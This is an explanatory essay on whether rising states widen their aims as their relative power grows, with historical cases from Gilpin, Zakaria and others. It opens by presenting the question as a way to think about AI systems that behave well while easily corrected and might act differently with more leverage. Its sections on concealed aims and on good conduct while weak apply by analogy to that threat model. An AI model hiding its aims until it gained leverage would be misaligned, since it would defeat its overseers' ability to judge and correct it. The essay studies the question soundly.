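# Whether rising states expand their aims as their relative power grows, and what that suggests about AI systems

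## The claim and the terms needed to test it

One of the oldest questions in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, is whether a state that grows stronger also comes to want more. In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. Many later realists, who explain foreign policy chiefly by the distribution of power among states, have held that a state's ambitions grow with its power. Others reply that what a state wants depends on the threats it faces, its leaders' ideas, its institutions or its desire for status, and they point to states that grew powerful without demanding much.

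People who study AI ask this question because an AI system may behave well while its operators can easily correct it or switch it off, and that behaviour may tell them little about what the system will do once it has more leverage. Leverage here means the ability to affect what people can do, which a system gains through its capabilities, its access and people's reliance on it. Observers also had to guess at the aims of rising states as those states gained power over others, and historians can now check many of those guesses against the archives.

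### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that a gain in relative power always widens a state's aims. The weak claim is that it tends to, so states that gain power widen their aims more often than states that do not.

*War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) comes close to the strong claim. Gilpin writes that a state seeks more territory, political influence or control of the world economy as its power increases, and he calls this pattern universal. But he also limits the claim. Beyond a certain point, each expansion costs more and brings in less, and the state stops when the next one would cost as much as it yields. Powerful groups at home may also find that expansion hurts them. He concludes that whether a state will in fact change the international system is indeterminate.

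*Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998) states the weak claim most plainly. It reviews several books whose writers Rose groups as "neoclassical realists". They argue that a rise in relative material power "eventually" leads to a more ambitious foreign policy, and a fall to a more modest one. The path is uneven because leaders misjudge their own strength and some governments cannot draw on their country's wealth. Rose calls these patterns "tendencies, not inexorable laws". An article in Russia in Global Affairs objects that structural realists "invariably" cast rising powers as spoilers, but the writers Rose reviews are more guarded.

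One clear case of a state that gained relative power without coming to want more would refute the strong claim, but not the weak one. Because the weak claim includes the word "eventually", its defenders can always answer that not enough time has passed. Rose concedes that qualifications of this kind make the theory harder to falsify and that this is a serious weakness. A usable version has to fix the period in advance and compare rising states with states whose relative power did not change.

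### Power, aims and conduct

Relative power is a state's material capabilities (wealth, population, armed force) compared with those of other states. Gilpin, who defines power similarly, admits that this leaves out morale and the quality of leadership. The political scientist Robert Dahl offers the main alternative, defining power as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. His definition is closer to ordinary speech, but it makes the present question circular, because anyone who infers a state's power from what it obtains will find that powerful states obtain more, whatever their leaders wanted. William Wohlforth, one of the writers Rose reviews, rejects Dahl's definition for much the same reason.

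Aims are the outcomes a state's leaders would choose to bring about. As Gilpin points out, only individuals and coalitions strictly have interests, so "the state's aims" is shorthand for the aims of whoever governs. Leaders can hold an aim they are far from able to achieve. Aims are also separate from the means used to pursue them. For example, two governments may both want a province, but one offers to buy it while the other prepares to invade. *Revisionism revisited* (Krickovic 2022) classifies states by both the scope of what they want to change and the means they are willing to use.

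Conduct is what a state does, such as annexing a province or leaving it alone, and it does not directly show what the leaders wanted. Wanting "more" can also mean two different things. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) separates the content of a state's goals (how far its preferred outcome lies from another state's) from their intensity (how much it values each additional bit of what is in dispute). A government that starts to threaten war over a border it has always disputed may have come to value the territory more, or may only have become stronger, without its aims having widened.

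A status quo state is content to keep the existing borders, rules and ranking of states, while a revisionist state wants to change them. A state may be content because it already has a lot, not because its aims are modest. Rose quotes a British official who said in 1934 that Britain already had most of the world and that "we only want to keep what we have got".

Scholars have usually placed states on a single line from satisfied to dissatisfied, according to the price they would pay to defend or overturn the existing order. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, object that such a line leaves out what the state is dissatisfied with. A state may seek a larger share of military power in order to defend the existing borders and institutions, and it is then hard to say where on the line it belongs. They use two dimensions, satisfaction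 with the distribution of military power and satisfaction with the rest of the international order, which yield four types:

- a status quo state accepts both;
- a reformist state accepts the distribution of power and wants different rules;
- a positionalist state accepts the rules and wants more power;
- a revolutionary state wants to overturn both.

States can move between these types. A government that began by asking for a higher rank may conclude, after repeated refusals, that it will never get one under the existing rules.

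A state can also become dissatisfied without any change in what its leaders want. If its power doubles while its share of territory and prestige stays the same, it may press for a larger share simply because it now can. Rose faults Randall Schweller, another of the writers he reviews, for not making clear whether revisionism comes from this kind of lag between a state's power and its share or from something inside the state. Most arguments about rising powers have the same ambiguity.

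### Four explanations of the same expansion

Suppose a state called Averne triples its income in thirty years and, in the thirtieth year, annexes an island off its coast. The growth and the annexation are public facts, but at least four different histories could have led to them.

Averne's ministers may have wanted the island all along. In year one they say openly that it has a fine harbour and that a fleet big enough to take it would cost half the budget. In year thirty the fleet costs a twentieth of the budget, and they send it. An *affordable aim* is one like this, which a state held all along but pursues only once greater power makes it cheap enough.

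Alternatively, the ministers agree privately in year one to seize the island when the navy is ready, and they tell their ambassadors to deny any interest in it. *Concealed aims* are those that leaders hold while their state is weak and deliberately hide until it is strong.

Suppose instead that in year one the island's ruler offers to sell it for a token sum and Averne's cabinet declines, seeing no use for it. Over the next decades Averne's merchants spread overseas, its schools begin to teach that great nations have naval bases, and by year thirty the cabinet thinks the island is indispensable. *New aims* are aims that leaders first held during the rise.

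It is also possible that no minister ever wanted the island. Averne leases a coaling station near it, raiders from the island attack the station, and a naval captain lands without orders and raises the flag. The cabinet keeps the island because withdrawing would be too embarrassing. This is *drawn-in expansion*, in which a state expands because each gain gives it more to defend, or because its agents on the spot act without orders.

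The last history is more plausible than it may sound. Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* reports that actors on the edge of a state or empire began nearly 25 percent of the important instances of great-power expansion without authorization from the capital. Anderson's book *Inadvertent Expansion* describes two steps: agents take territory without authorization, and leaders in the capital then accept or reject it. The first step is more likely where the capital has little control over its agents. The 25 percent figure covers only unauthorized seizures, so it excludes cases in which the capital ordered each new advance to protect the previous one.

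The claim is true as worded only if growing power gives a state's leaders new aims. If they already had the aims but lacked the means to pursue them, or were concealing them, power changes what the state does but not what its leaders want. If the state is drawn into expansion, it gains territory first, and its leaders come to want it afterwards, if at all. The literature often fails to distinguish these cases. Rose summarizes the neoclassical realists as holding that states want more influence rather than less and pursue it "to the extent that they are able to do so", which describes a constant desire for influence and growing means to pursue it. In a note to the same sentence, he quotes Fareed Zakaria, one of the school, as saying that "increased resources give rise to greater ambitions", which implies that the desire itself grows.

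Economics offers a way to keep the two apart. Gilpin borrows from it the indifference curve, a line joining combinations of two goods that a buyer values equally, and treats a state as a buyer of security, welfare and influence. A simple version of the idea runs as follows. A government has resources *m*, faces a price *p* for each unit of influence abroad, and spends a fixed share *a* of its resources on influence. The amount it buys is

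*x* = *a* × *m* / *p*.

With *a* = 0.1, *m* = 100 and *p* = 1, the state buys 10 units. Doubling its resources, halving the price or doubling the share would each raise that to 20. The first two changes belong to affordable aims and the third to new aims, but someone who sees only the jump from 10 to 20 cannot tell them apart. Gilpin does not keep them fully separate either, since he lets a fall in the cost of conquest alter the slope of the indifference curve, whereas in textbook theory a change of price leaves tastes alone. The share helps distinguish them, because it stays at a tenth in the first two cases and rises to a fifth in the third. But a rising share does not prove that a state has new aims, because influence may be a luxury, on which any state spends a larger share as it grows richer.

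New aims can also seem like self-defence to those who hold them. Melvyn Leffler's study of American policy in the early Cold War, as Rose describes it, found that the Truman administration's worries about the Soviet Union came partly from America's own increased strength. Officials worried more about a possible future challenge to America's broader environment than about any immediate military threat, and a weaker country could not have defined its interests so broadly.

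### Evidence that separates the explanations

Four kinds of evidence help most. The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | Private papers from the weak period | Timing of expansion | Change of leader | Opportunities while weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable aims | Leaders record the wish and the cost that rules it out | Follows a fall in cost, such as a bigger fleet or a rival's collapse | Makes little difference | Leaders decline expensive chances and take cheap ones |
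| Concealed aims | Leaders record the wish and a decision to hide it | Follows the point at which others can no longer stop the rise | Ends the plan unless successors share it | Leaders decline even cheap chances that would cause alarm |
| New aims | No trace of the wish, or an explicit rejection of it | Follows a change in ideas or in the ruling coalition | Often coincides with the start of expansion | Leaders decline cheap chances because they do not want them |
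| Drawn-in expansion | No plan for the territory, or orders against taking it | Follows an earlier gain or an incident on the frontier | Matters less than a change of local commander | The capital declines beforehand and accepts afterwards |

Private papers are the best of these sources, though they have gaps. Leaders seldom write memoranda about things they think impossible, so a record of them explicitly rejecting an aim while their state was weak is much stronger evidence that the aim was new than silence is. Public statements are nearly useless for telling concealed aims from new ones, because a successful deception leaves the same public record as a sincere change of mind. But they can rule out concealment if the government announced the aim while it was weak.

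Timing is easier to misread. Rose, drawing on work by Zakaria and Thomas Christensen, reports that power usually grows gradually while leaders' awareness of it jumps, often after a war or a crisis. A state that becomes rich in one decade and expands two decades later may therefore have had the same aims all along, with leaders who were slow to notice that it could now pursue them. An expansion that begins within months of a new government taking office, after a generation of steady growth, does suggest new aims. But if that government took office because of a dispute unrelated to the growth, the state's growing power did not cause its aims to widen, even though they widened during its rise.

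### Why good conduct while weak is poor evidence

Contemporaries rarely see a rising state's internal papers, so they must judge its aims by its conduct. But all four explanations predict good conduct early on: the state lacks the power to get what it wants, is hiding what it wants, does not want it yet, or has no outposts that would draw it into further expansion. Yoder argues that leaders of a weak state cooperate whether their aims are hostile or friendly, because stronger states can punish them for overreaching. Hostile leaders also have a motive to hide their aims, since showing them too soon would provoke opposition that could stop the rise. His example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown no significant revisionism. Some American observers noted that a China with hostile aims would have behaved the same way.

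An invented example shows how little an observer learns from a weak state's cooperation. Suppose that 95 in 100 friendly rising states cooperate while weak, and that 90 in 100 hostile ones do too. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees cooperation should raise the probability that the state is friendly from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

A state's early conduct still gives some information about its aims. Yoder notes that in formal models of the problem, the greediest states do not wait, because what they want is worth the risk of a fight now. Patience is therefore evidence against the most extreme aims, though not against merely large ones. A state reveals more when it passes up an easy chance to expand. If 60 in 100 friendly states would forgo such a chance and only 20 in 100 hostile ones would, the same observer should raise the probability that the state is friendly from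 50 percent to 75. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* test a standard model of how wary states build trust. Their results support the direction of such effects, although the players risk far less than a government does.

This kind of restraint has drawbacks even for friendly states. Territory may protect them against a third party, so they too will sometimes seize it, which makes a seizure weak evidence of hostile aims. Poor cooperation is similarly ambiguous, because a rising state that likes the existing order may still leave the leading state to maintain it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had trouble telling whether a protectionist United States was free-riding in this way or would become an opponent of open trade.

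### Why refusals have to count

Stronger states can reach further and have more opportunities to expand, so their gains can rise even as they become less willing to take territory. A history that counts only annexations will therefore make almost any rising state look increasingly eager to expand. For example, if a state takes two territories out of four chances in its weak decade and eight out of forty in its strong one, its gains quadruple, but the share of chances it takes falls from half to a fifth.

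Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* attempts the fuller count for the United States. According to *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, a review in The National Interest, he tallied every "opportunity" for "expansion" between 1865 and 1908 and how American leaders responded. The quotation marks are the reviewer's. To make such a list, a researcher has to decide which opportunities were real, given what they would have required, and what would have counted as taking them. Refusals also leave fewer records than conquests, which biases even a careful list against them.

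Whether a failure to expand shows narrow aims depends on who refused and why. A cabinet that turns down an island because it sees no use for it has narrow aims, while a president who wants the island but cannot get the money from the legislature has wide aims and a weak government, even though the map looks the same in both cases. *Inadvertent Expansion* adds cases in which leaders' decisions did not match their wishes, with some reluctantly accepting territory and others turning down territory in which they were deeply interested.

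## Theories of why aims should or should not grow with power

Realists have given three main reasons to expect states to want more as they grow stronger. Expansion becomes easier, no state is fully safe without an authority above it, and each gain gives the state new interests. Some of the sharpest critics of these arguments are also realists.

### Thucydides and Morgenthau

All three reasons already appear, in some form, in Thucydides. In one speech, Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that fear first led Athens to build its empire, and that honour and profit became motives later. They add that giving up the empire had by then become dangerous, because any subjects who left would have gone over to Sparta. In 415 BC the general Alcibiades used a similar argument to persuade the Athenian assembly to invade Sicily. He said Athens could not choose where its empire should end, because it risked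 being ruled itself if it stopped ruling others.

These speakers had good reason to present expansion as unavoidable. Another general, Nicias, argued against the Sicilian expedition, so Athenians disagreed about whether their power required them to expand. The expedition ended two years later with the loss of almost the whole force.

Rose uses another line from Thucydides, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", to sum up the view that relative power sets the limits of foreign policy. But a limit on what a state can do does not by itself explain why the state would want more.

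Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, thought states expand their reach as they grow stronger because of human nature. In *Scientific Man versus Power Politics* (1946), he described a desire to dominate that has no natural limit and stops only where other people stop it. A stronger state meets fewer obstacles, so it can go further in pursuing a desire it already had. Because this explanation treats the desire as constant, it cannot show why equally strong states want different things. Morgenthau allowed for such differences in *Politics among Nations* (1948), where he distinguished states that try to keep the existing distribution of power from states that try to overturn it.

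Morgenthau's school, the classical realists, also warned of hubris. An essay on E-International Relations summarizes their view as being that great powers are tempted to overreach as their power grows. If success creates new desires, this overreach reflects new aims. But it may also reflect an error about means, in which leaders overrate their strength and attempt something they had always wanted.

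### Gilpin's calculation

In *Stability and Change* (1981), the second chapter of *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin assumes that every state wants more control over whatever parts of the international system make its values and interests more secure. Those interests may be security, profit or welfare, so his argument does not depend on a lust for power. A state tries to change the system only if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, has the resources to meet those costs, and is willing to spend them.

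States grow at different rates, and faster growth makes change easier for some of them. The borders, rules and ranking of states still reflect an older distribution of power, so a rising state can gain by challenging them. Gilpin thinks that war has usually settled such disputes. In power transition theory, a related school, this is also the dangerous period.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a state's leaders have three aims, which they value at 100, 60 and 30. Each aim costs 50 divided by the state's power relative to its main rival, so the cost is 50 when the two are equal. If *v* is the value of an aim and *r* is relative power, the state pursues the aim when

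*v* > 50 / *r*.

| Relative power | Cost of each aim | Net gain, aim worth 100 | Net gain, aim worth 60 | Net gain, aim worth 30 | Aims pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83.3 | 16.7 | −23.3 | −53.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | −20 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 35 | 5 | 3 |

The state's leaders value each aim exactly as they did at the start, but a foreign observer who saw one demand become three might well conclude that the state had grown more ambitious.

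The example also shows why demands can come in jumps. The second aim becomes worthwhile when relative power passes 0.83, and the third when it passes 1.67. Between those points the state's relative power doubles but it makes no new demands, so an observer who saw only that period would think the rising state was content with its existing aims.

If the values are fixed, the process should also run in reverse, so a state whose relative power falls from 2 back to 1 should drop its third aim. Gilpin doubted that declining states often do this, because withdrawal signals weakness, encourages challengers and unsettles allies. But the evidence suggests that retrenchment is more common than he thought. According to E-International Relations, MacDonald and Parent examined eighteen cases of great-power decline since 1870 and found retrenchment in eleven to fifteen of them, depending on how they defined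 it. Still, retrenchment doesn't show that a state wants less, since a government can give up a commitment it still wishes it could keep.

The same arithmetic can represent interests that grow with reach if one gain can change the value of another. Suppose the state, still at a relative power of 1, gains a province, its second aim. Raiders now cross the new border from the territory that is its third aim. The leaders come to value that territory at 55 instead of 30, so they go after it although their relative power has not changed. This drawn-in expansion may stop if the next border is a coast or mountain range that is easier to hold. A gain can also lower the value of the next one, as when a state that has one good harbour has little use for another.

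### What the calculation leaves out

Gilpin's model takes the values 100, 60 and 30 as given, so it cannot explain where they came from or why they might change. In a note to *War and Change in World Politics*, he concedes that economists lack an adequate theory for predicting changes in demand. This is a large gap for the present question, because a state has new aims, rather than old ones it can now pursue, only if what its leaders value has changed.

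The model also does not explain why some aims are on the list and others are not. Gilpin observes that religion weighed heavily in the foreign policy of early modern Europe, that liberalism and conservatism mattered more after the French Revolution, and that economic goals gained ground in the twentieth century. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquest was the main way for a state to become richer or safer. Later, a state could also do so through trade and the rules that govern it. Two states that grew equally fast in different centuries might therefore have quite different aims, which no one could infer from their growth.

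A state's values are also those of whoever governs it, so a change in the ruling coalition can suddenly alter them while the state's power stays the same.

Finally, Gilpin's model is hard to test. Historians cannot directly observe the values that enter the calculation, so a defender of the model can always explain inaction by saying that the costs must have been too high. Cabinet minutes in which ministers never weigh costs and benefits would not refute it, because Gilpin says only that states behave *as if* they made such calculations. Testing the model requires separate evidence of how much leaders valued an aim, such as the price they offered for a territory before they could seize it.

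### Insecurity without a higher authority

Offensive realists hold that states seek as much power as they can safely get, because nobody else will protect them. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, makes this argument in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest. Other states have weapons, and there is always some chance that they are hostile. A state in trouble has no police to call, a problem he names "9-1-1" after the American emergency number. The best protection is therefore to be much stronger than every other state, and great powers look for chances to gain that advantage.

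Mearsheimer does not think a state can gain control of the world, because oceans make it hard to conquer distant great powers and nationalism makes it hard to rule hostile populations. The most a state can achieve is regional hegemony, or dominance of its own part of the world. But a state that achieves this acquires what he calls "a further aim" of stopping any other great power from doing the same elsewhere, because a rival with no enemies near home would be free to make trouble in other regions.

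Offensive realists hold that a state's final aim, survival, never changes, but its intermediate aims change as it gains power. A weak state struggling to hold its own frontier has no reason to care who dominates a distant continent, but a regional hegemon does. Eric Labs extends this reasoning to wartime and expects a state's war aims to widen as it wins. If offensive realists are right, a rising state can sincerely say it has no interest in a region and later develop one.

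The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that more power makes a state safer. In a hypothetical case, a state that does not expand faces a 5 percent risk of a disastrous attack. Expansion would cut that risk to 2 percent but add a 10 percent risk of losing a war against a coalition. A government that cared only about survival would not expand.

Mearsheimer's own list of cases raises the same doubt. He counts one modern state that achieved regional hegemony, the United States, and five that made serious attempts and failed: Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. One success in six attempts is weak support for seeking hegemony as a way to survive. Offensive realists can answer that the potential gain was large and that the five might have been no safer if they had held back. Settling this would require comparing the six with states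 that could have sought hegemony but did not, which the list leaves out.

### Neoclassical realism

Rose distinguishes the neoclassical realists from both Gilpin's generation and the offensive realists by how they explain the effect of power on policy. Offensive realists expect a state's international position to shape its conduct fairly directly. Neoclassical realists agree that relative power comes first, but add that leaders have to perceive it and governments have to be able to use it. They also assume a different motive, in which states that cannot easily tell whether security is scarce or plentiful respond by trying to control their surroundings.

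Both additions fit the numerical example. Suppose a state has a relative power of 2, but its leaders believe it is equal to its rival. They will think each aim costs 50 and pursue two aims instead of three. If they judge the state's power correctly but can use only half of it, each aim does cost 50, and they again pursue two. Fareed Zakaria bases his account of the United States on this second possibility.

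The historical studies that Rose reviews suggest that such errors are common. Aaron Friedberg found that British officials around 1900 often judged their country's decline by simple numerical indicators, which they trusted because these measures were familiar. Their views changed slowly and unevenly, though crises sped up the change. William Wohlforth found a recurring pattern in the Cold War. Both superpowers noticed a shift in power, the Soviet Union pressed for more prestige, and a series of crises then showed that the two sides had drawn different conclusions from the shift. In Wohlforth's account, Soviet leaders demanded more when they thought they had become stronger, which supports the weak claim, at least for perceived power.

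Thomas Christensen argues that Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958 each wanted to mobilize his country for a long-term contest in which the Soviet Union was the main concern, but found the public unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. Both used conflict between America and China to win support for this effort, though neither wanted that conflict for its own sake. If he is right, a state's conduct can make its aims look larger than they are, as well as hide them.

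These refinements also make the theory hard to refute, because a neoclassical realist can always blame inattentive leaders or a weak government when a state fails to expand. Wohlforth admits that no single measure of capabilities would have predicted how the superpowers perceived each other's power. The best way to address this problem is to establish what leaders believed from documents written before the decision, rather than inferring their beliefs from the decision itself.

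### Defensive realism

Defensive realists see power as a means to security, so they think a secure state has little reason to seek more power. Many of them build on Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) assumes only that states want to survive. Waltz warned that a state can be too strong as well as too weak, as Fiammenghi notes in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011). Weakness may invite attack, and great strength may lead other states to arm and ally against the strong state. Waltz did not claim to explain the foreign policy of particular states, but his followers have tried to.

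Defensive realists argue that security is often plentiful and that most governments can learn this from experience. If they are right, growing power should often reduce a state's demands. A country that needed a buffer zone against a stronger neighbour can do without it once the neighbour is no longer stronger. Defensive realists must then explain why strong states have so often expanded.

Stephen Van Evera argues that states expand because their leaders overestimate how easy conquest is. When attack has the advantage over defence, or leaders believe it does, each side has reason to strike first and to want more territory as a buffer. In his view, European states since the Middle Ages have been insecure largely because they wrongly thought security was hard to achieve. On his account, a rising state that wants more is making a mistake that better information could correct.

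Rose reports that neoclassical realists see little sense in building a theory on the search for security and then adding that states usually misjudge how secure they are. A defensive realist could fairly reply that knowing what a well-informed state would do helps to identify these errors, but the theory would still rely on the errors to explain most of what states do.

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder traces expansion to domestic coalitions. He argues that groups with a concentrated interest in some kind of expansion trade support with one another, while the rest of the country pays much of the cost. Suppose an army, a navy and a group of exporters each want their own programme, worth 40 to them and costing the country 60. Each group pays 10 towards every programme, and everyone else pays the remaining 30. If the groups agree to back all three programmes, each receives 40 and pays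 30, for a net gain of 10. The rest of the country loses 90, and the country as a whole loses 60.

The resulting policy is more ambitious than any one group intended. To win public support for it, the partners say that expansion is necessary for security, and in time some leaders come to believe this themselves. Snyder thinks such bargains are most likely where a few compact groups dominate politics, which he connects with late and rapid industrialization. This matters for both the strong and weak claims, because if fast industrial growth both made a state powerful and put such a coalition in charge, the state's aims would widen as its power grew, but the growth in power would not be the cause.

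Domestic explanations also have problems. Rose points out that states with similar political systems often behave differently abroad, while dissimilar states in similar positions often behave alike. According to Fiammenghi, offensive realists also object that if states were content to keep their relative position, their efforts to protect themselves would hardly ever alarm one another, yet they often do. Fiammenghi adds that defensive and offensive realists both turn to domestic politics when their predictions fail. Defensive realists use it to explain why states expand without being threatened, and offensive realists to explain why states pass up opportunities.

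### When more power makes a state less secure

Fiammenghi tries to reconcile the two schools by arguing that the relation between power and security changes direction as power grows. He defines security as a state's probability of survival and power as its aggregate capabilities relative to those of other states.

In this theory, a weak state that grows stronger at first becomes safer, because it is a more useful ally and a harder target. Its enemies might like to unite against it, but it is not yet dangerous enough to justify the effort. As it continues to grow, its allies need its protection less and have more reason to fear that it will control them. Some of them leave, and neutral states begin to join the other side. Beyond a point called the security threshold, each further gain in strength makes the state less safe. If it keeps growing, it may pass an "absolute" threshold at which no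 coalition could defeat it. Other states then stop resisting and side with it, so its security rises again.

He puts the security threshold at roughly a third of the military resources in the system, because Jack Levy and William Thompson found that continental European powers provoked opposing coalitions when they held about that share. The absolute threshold would be half if coalitions took no effort to organize. Since they always take some, his rough estimate is 45 percent.

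A state that cared only about survival would therefore behave differently at different levels of power, even though its aim stayed the same. With 20 percent of the system's capabilities it should try to gain more, and at 33 percent it should stop. At 40 percent it would have to choose between retreating and continuing to expand through the most dangerous range.

Gilpin's example also assumes that the cost of each aim always falls as the state grows stronger. Suppose instead that at a relative power of 2 the state provokes a coalition whose resistance adds 40 to the cost of each aim, raising it to 65. Only the aim worth 100 still justifies its cost, so the state pursues fewer aims than it did at a relative power of 1. If it reaches 4 and its opponents give in, the cost falls to 12.5 and it pursues all three aims.

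Fiammenghi's historical examples fit this pattern well. France was safest around 1739, when it was not overwhelmingly strong. By 1807 it was the strongest power in Europe, but its security was increasingly at risk. Germany was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887 but less secure. He uses the curve to explain why the United States expanded in the early nineteenth century, when it was still weak, and why Britain and Russia held back after 1815, when, according to historians, both were close to dominance.

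The figures are less well supported. Fiammenghi acknowledges that the one-third mark may look arbitrary and calls it a first approximation. He also bases it only on continental powers. In later work, Levy and Thompson found that states seldom combined against the leading naval power, and were even less likely to do so as that power grew. Fiammenghi discounts this finding because their naval leaders included Portugal and the Netherlands, which were nowhere near dominating the system. The United States is a harder case for him, because no coalition formed to stop its rise. Part of his answer is that the Soviet Union roughly matched it for decades and then unexpectedly collapsed. This helps explain the absence of a coalition during the Cold War, but not in the half-century before it.

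Even if the curve has the right shape, it describes only what a security-seeking government would have reason to do. Leaders may knowingly cross the threshold if they want an empire for its own sake, or stop well short of it if they see no use for one.

### Ideas that fail and ideas that are ready

Gilpin's model leaves open why leaders come to value different things. Jeffrey Legro addresses this question in *What China Will Want* (2007), arguing that neither growing power nor growing trade determines what a rising state will seek. In his account, governments act on widely shared ideas about whether their country should join the existing international order, keep apart from it or try to overturn it. These ideas tend to outlast particular leaders, partly because institutions and careers depend on them and partly because critics find it hard to unite around an alternative.

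In Legro's theory, a governing idea changes in two steps. First, the idea has to fail, meaning the government follows it and gets results clearly worse than its supporters had led people to expect. Critics then need a replacement that already has substantial support and soon appears to work. If there is no such replacement, or if the critics split among several, the old idea usually stays in place.

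This argument implies that a successful rise should leave a state's aims mostly unchanged, because success strengthens support for the policy that people credit for it. Aims should change after a setback, and may narrow as easily as widen. Gilpin would instead expect new demands when growth gives a state the means to pursue them, even if everything is going well. Historians can therefore compare the two arguments by checking whether aims changed after setbacks or as power grew.

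After the First World War, the United States was stronger than ever, yet it went back to avoiding commitments in Europe. In Legro's account, the country had broken with this tradition by entering the war, and disappointment with the results made the tradition look wise. Staying out visibly failed in 1941, and by then supporters of a larger role had an alternative ready.

Realists can reply that growing power produces the new ideas. Few people in a weak country campaign for world leadership, so that idea may become "ready" to replace the old one only once the country is strong enough to pursue it. Leffler's findings on the early Cold War support this reply because, as Rose points out, America's ideals and institutions had not changed since it defined its interests more narrowly. Legro could answer that Americans kept their ideals but changed their minds about how to act on them. The twenty-year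 delay after 1918 then supports his view, although the United States did adopt wider aims, which supports the claim that power "eventually" has this effect.

His theory has a problem similar to Gilpin's. Almost every government suffers some failures, so an analyst can easily pick the one that came just before a change of course and call it decisive. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to define failure in advance, for example as a lost war or a slump that supporters had promised the policy would prevent. They would also need to count the failures after which nothing changed.

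## The United States, 1865–1945

By 1885 the United States was the richest country in the world but still a minor military, political and diplomatic power. The Civil War (1861–65) had shown that it could raise and equip enormous armies, and its economy then grew rapidly for decades. Yet it turned down most chances to extend its influence abroad until about 1890. In 1898 it went to war with Spain and gained the Philippines, Puerto Rico, Guam and effective control of Cuba. Zakaria, in *From Wealth to Power* (1998), asks why such a rich country waited so long to expand. A second puzzle is why it annexed so little after 1898, when it was even stronger.

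### A rich nation with a weak government

Zakaria's answer depends on distinguishing national power, which is everything a country has, from state power, which is the part that the central government can extract and use. According to Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria measures a state's strength by the scope of what it does, its autonomy from society, its internal coherence and its capacity to raise resources.

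After the Civil War the federal bureaucracy was tiny, and state and local governments took in far more revenue than Washington did. Presidents and the Senate also fought over who controlled foreign policy. William Seward, secretary of state from 1861 to 1869, had large plans for expansion. Alan Ryan's book review *A theory of growing concerns* (Times Higher Education, 1998) describes how Senator Charles Sumner set out to frustrate those plans.

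The government grew stronger in the 1880s and 1890s, mainly because it had to deal with domestic problems created by industrialization. Reformers reduced the number of jobs politicians could give to supporters, and the foreign service and armed forces expanded. According to the passage Rose quotes, by the mid-1890s the executive could bypass Congress or coerce it into expanding American interests abroad. The victory over Spain then made American leaders more aware of their country's strength.

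Zakaria tested this explanation on 54 opportunities to expand. *From Wealth to Power* (1999), a review published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organization, gives the results for each period. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those results.

| | 1865–1889 | 1889–1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 22 | 32 |
| Opportunities that led to expansion | 6 | 25 |
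| Share taken | 27% | 78% |
| Expansions per year | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Opportunities came nearly twice as often in the second period, and the government was almost three times as likely to take one, so more frequent opportunities explain only part of the increase. Zakaria judged that 15 of the 22 early cases fitted his theory, two fitted defensive realism, and five were too unclear to classify.

The opportunities Zakaria studied were cases in which the United States considered expanding its influence, in places such as Canada and the Dominican Republic. He used "expansion" broadly, to include an activist foreign policy and participation in great-power diplomacy as well as taking colonies. According to FEE, the two most important early expansions were the purchase of Alaska in 1867 and the start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s, though a navy is a means of expanding rather than a gain in itself.

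A list of things that leaders considered leaves out anything they never thought of wanting, so it is a good record of how often the government acted on its aims but poor evidence of whether those aims multiplied. If Zakaria is right, most of the change after 1889 came from the government becoming able to pursue aims it already had. Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, achieved much of what Seward had wanted forty years earlier because he had a stronger government behind him.

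### Objections to Zakaria

The historian Robert Beisner, who reviewed Zakaria's book for The National Interest, thinks state capacity cannot explain as much as Zakaria claims. He compares Zakaria's account of 1898 to saying that Kennedy and Johnson went into Vietnam once they had enough troops and aircraft. Beisner gives more weight to ideas. American policy became much more active when Franklin Roosevelt succeeded Herbert Hoover in 1933, and again when Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter in 1981. Beisner doubts that leaders' views of state capacity explain either change. Hoover distrusted strong central government on principle, so the state's weakness under him was partly a choice.

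Zakaria concedes that no theory can cover every case, and according to Times Higher Education's reviewer, he mentions in passing that his own is little use for the 1930s. That is a large exception, because the federal government was far stronger in 1935 than in 1898, yet it was trying to stay out of other countries' wars.

Beisner also objects that Zakaria treats state power and threat as competing explanations. Contrary to defensive realism, Zakaria found that the United States usually pulled back when it faced a real threat and became more active as it grew safer. Beisner disputes two of the cases behind this finding. In the 1860s France had troops in Mexico, and Seward delayed before forcing them out, which Zakaria treats as a retreat and Beisner calls deft. Beisner also does not accept that Washington backed down in its dispute with Britain over Venezuela in 1895–96. He asks why both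 state power and threat could not have shaped American policy.

Lynn-Jones (1998), in *Realism and America's Rise*, is persuaded that the United States sought a larger role when its leaders saw its power increase, but he finds Zakaria's critique of defensive realism "more stimulating than convincing". According to another review of *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria's main complaint against that theory is that "security" is subjective and "threat" can be stretched to fit almost anything. The complaint is fair, but a historian who sets too strict a test for a real threat will miss cases in which leaders acted out of fear, and Hawaii in 1898 may be one of them.

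President James Polk, who took office in 1845, is an awkward case for Zakaria. Polk conquered California and much of the Southwest from Mexico, though FEE's reviewer says his government was far weaker than Grover Cleveland's in 1885–89. The reviewer concludes that resources make expansion possible, but the ideology of those in power decides whether it happens. Zakaria could answer that thinly settled land next door is easier to take than islands across an ocean. But he would then have to judge state power against how hard each target was to take. Otherwise, he could not tell from his count whether expansion was due to a stronger government or easier targets.

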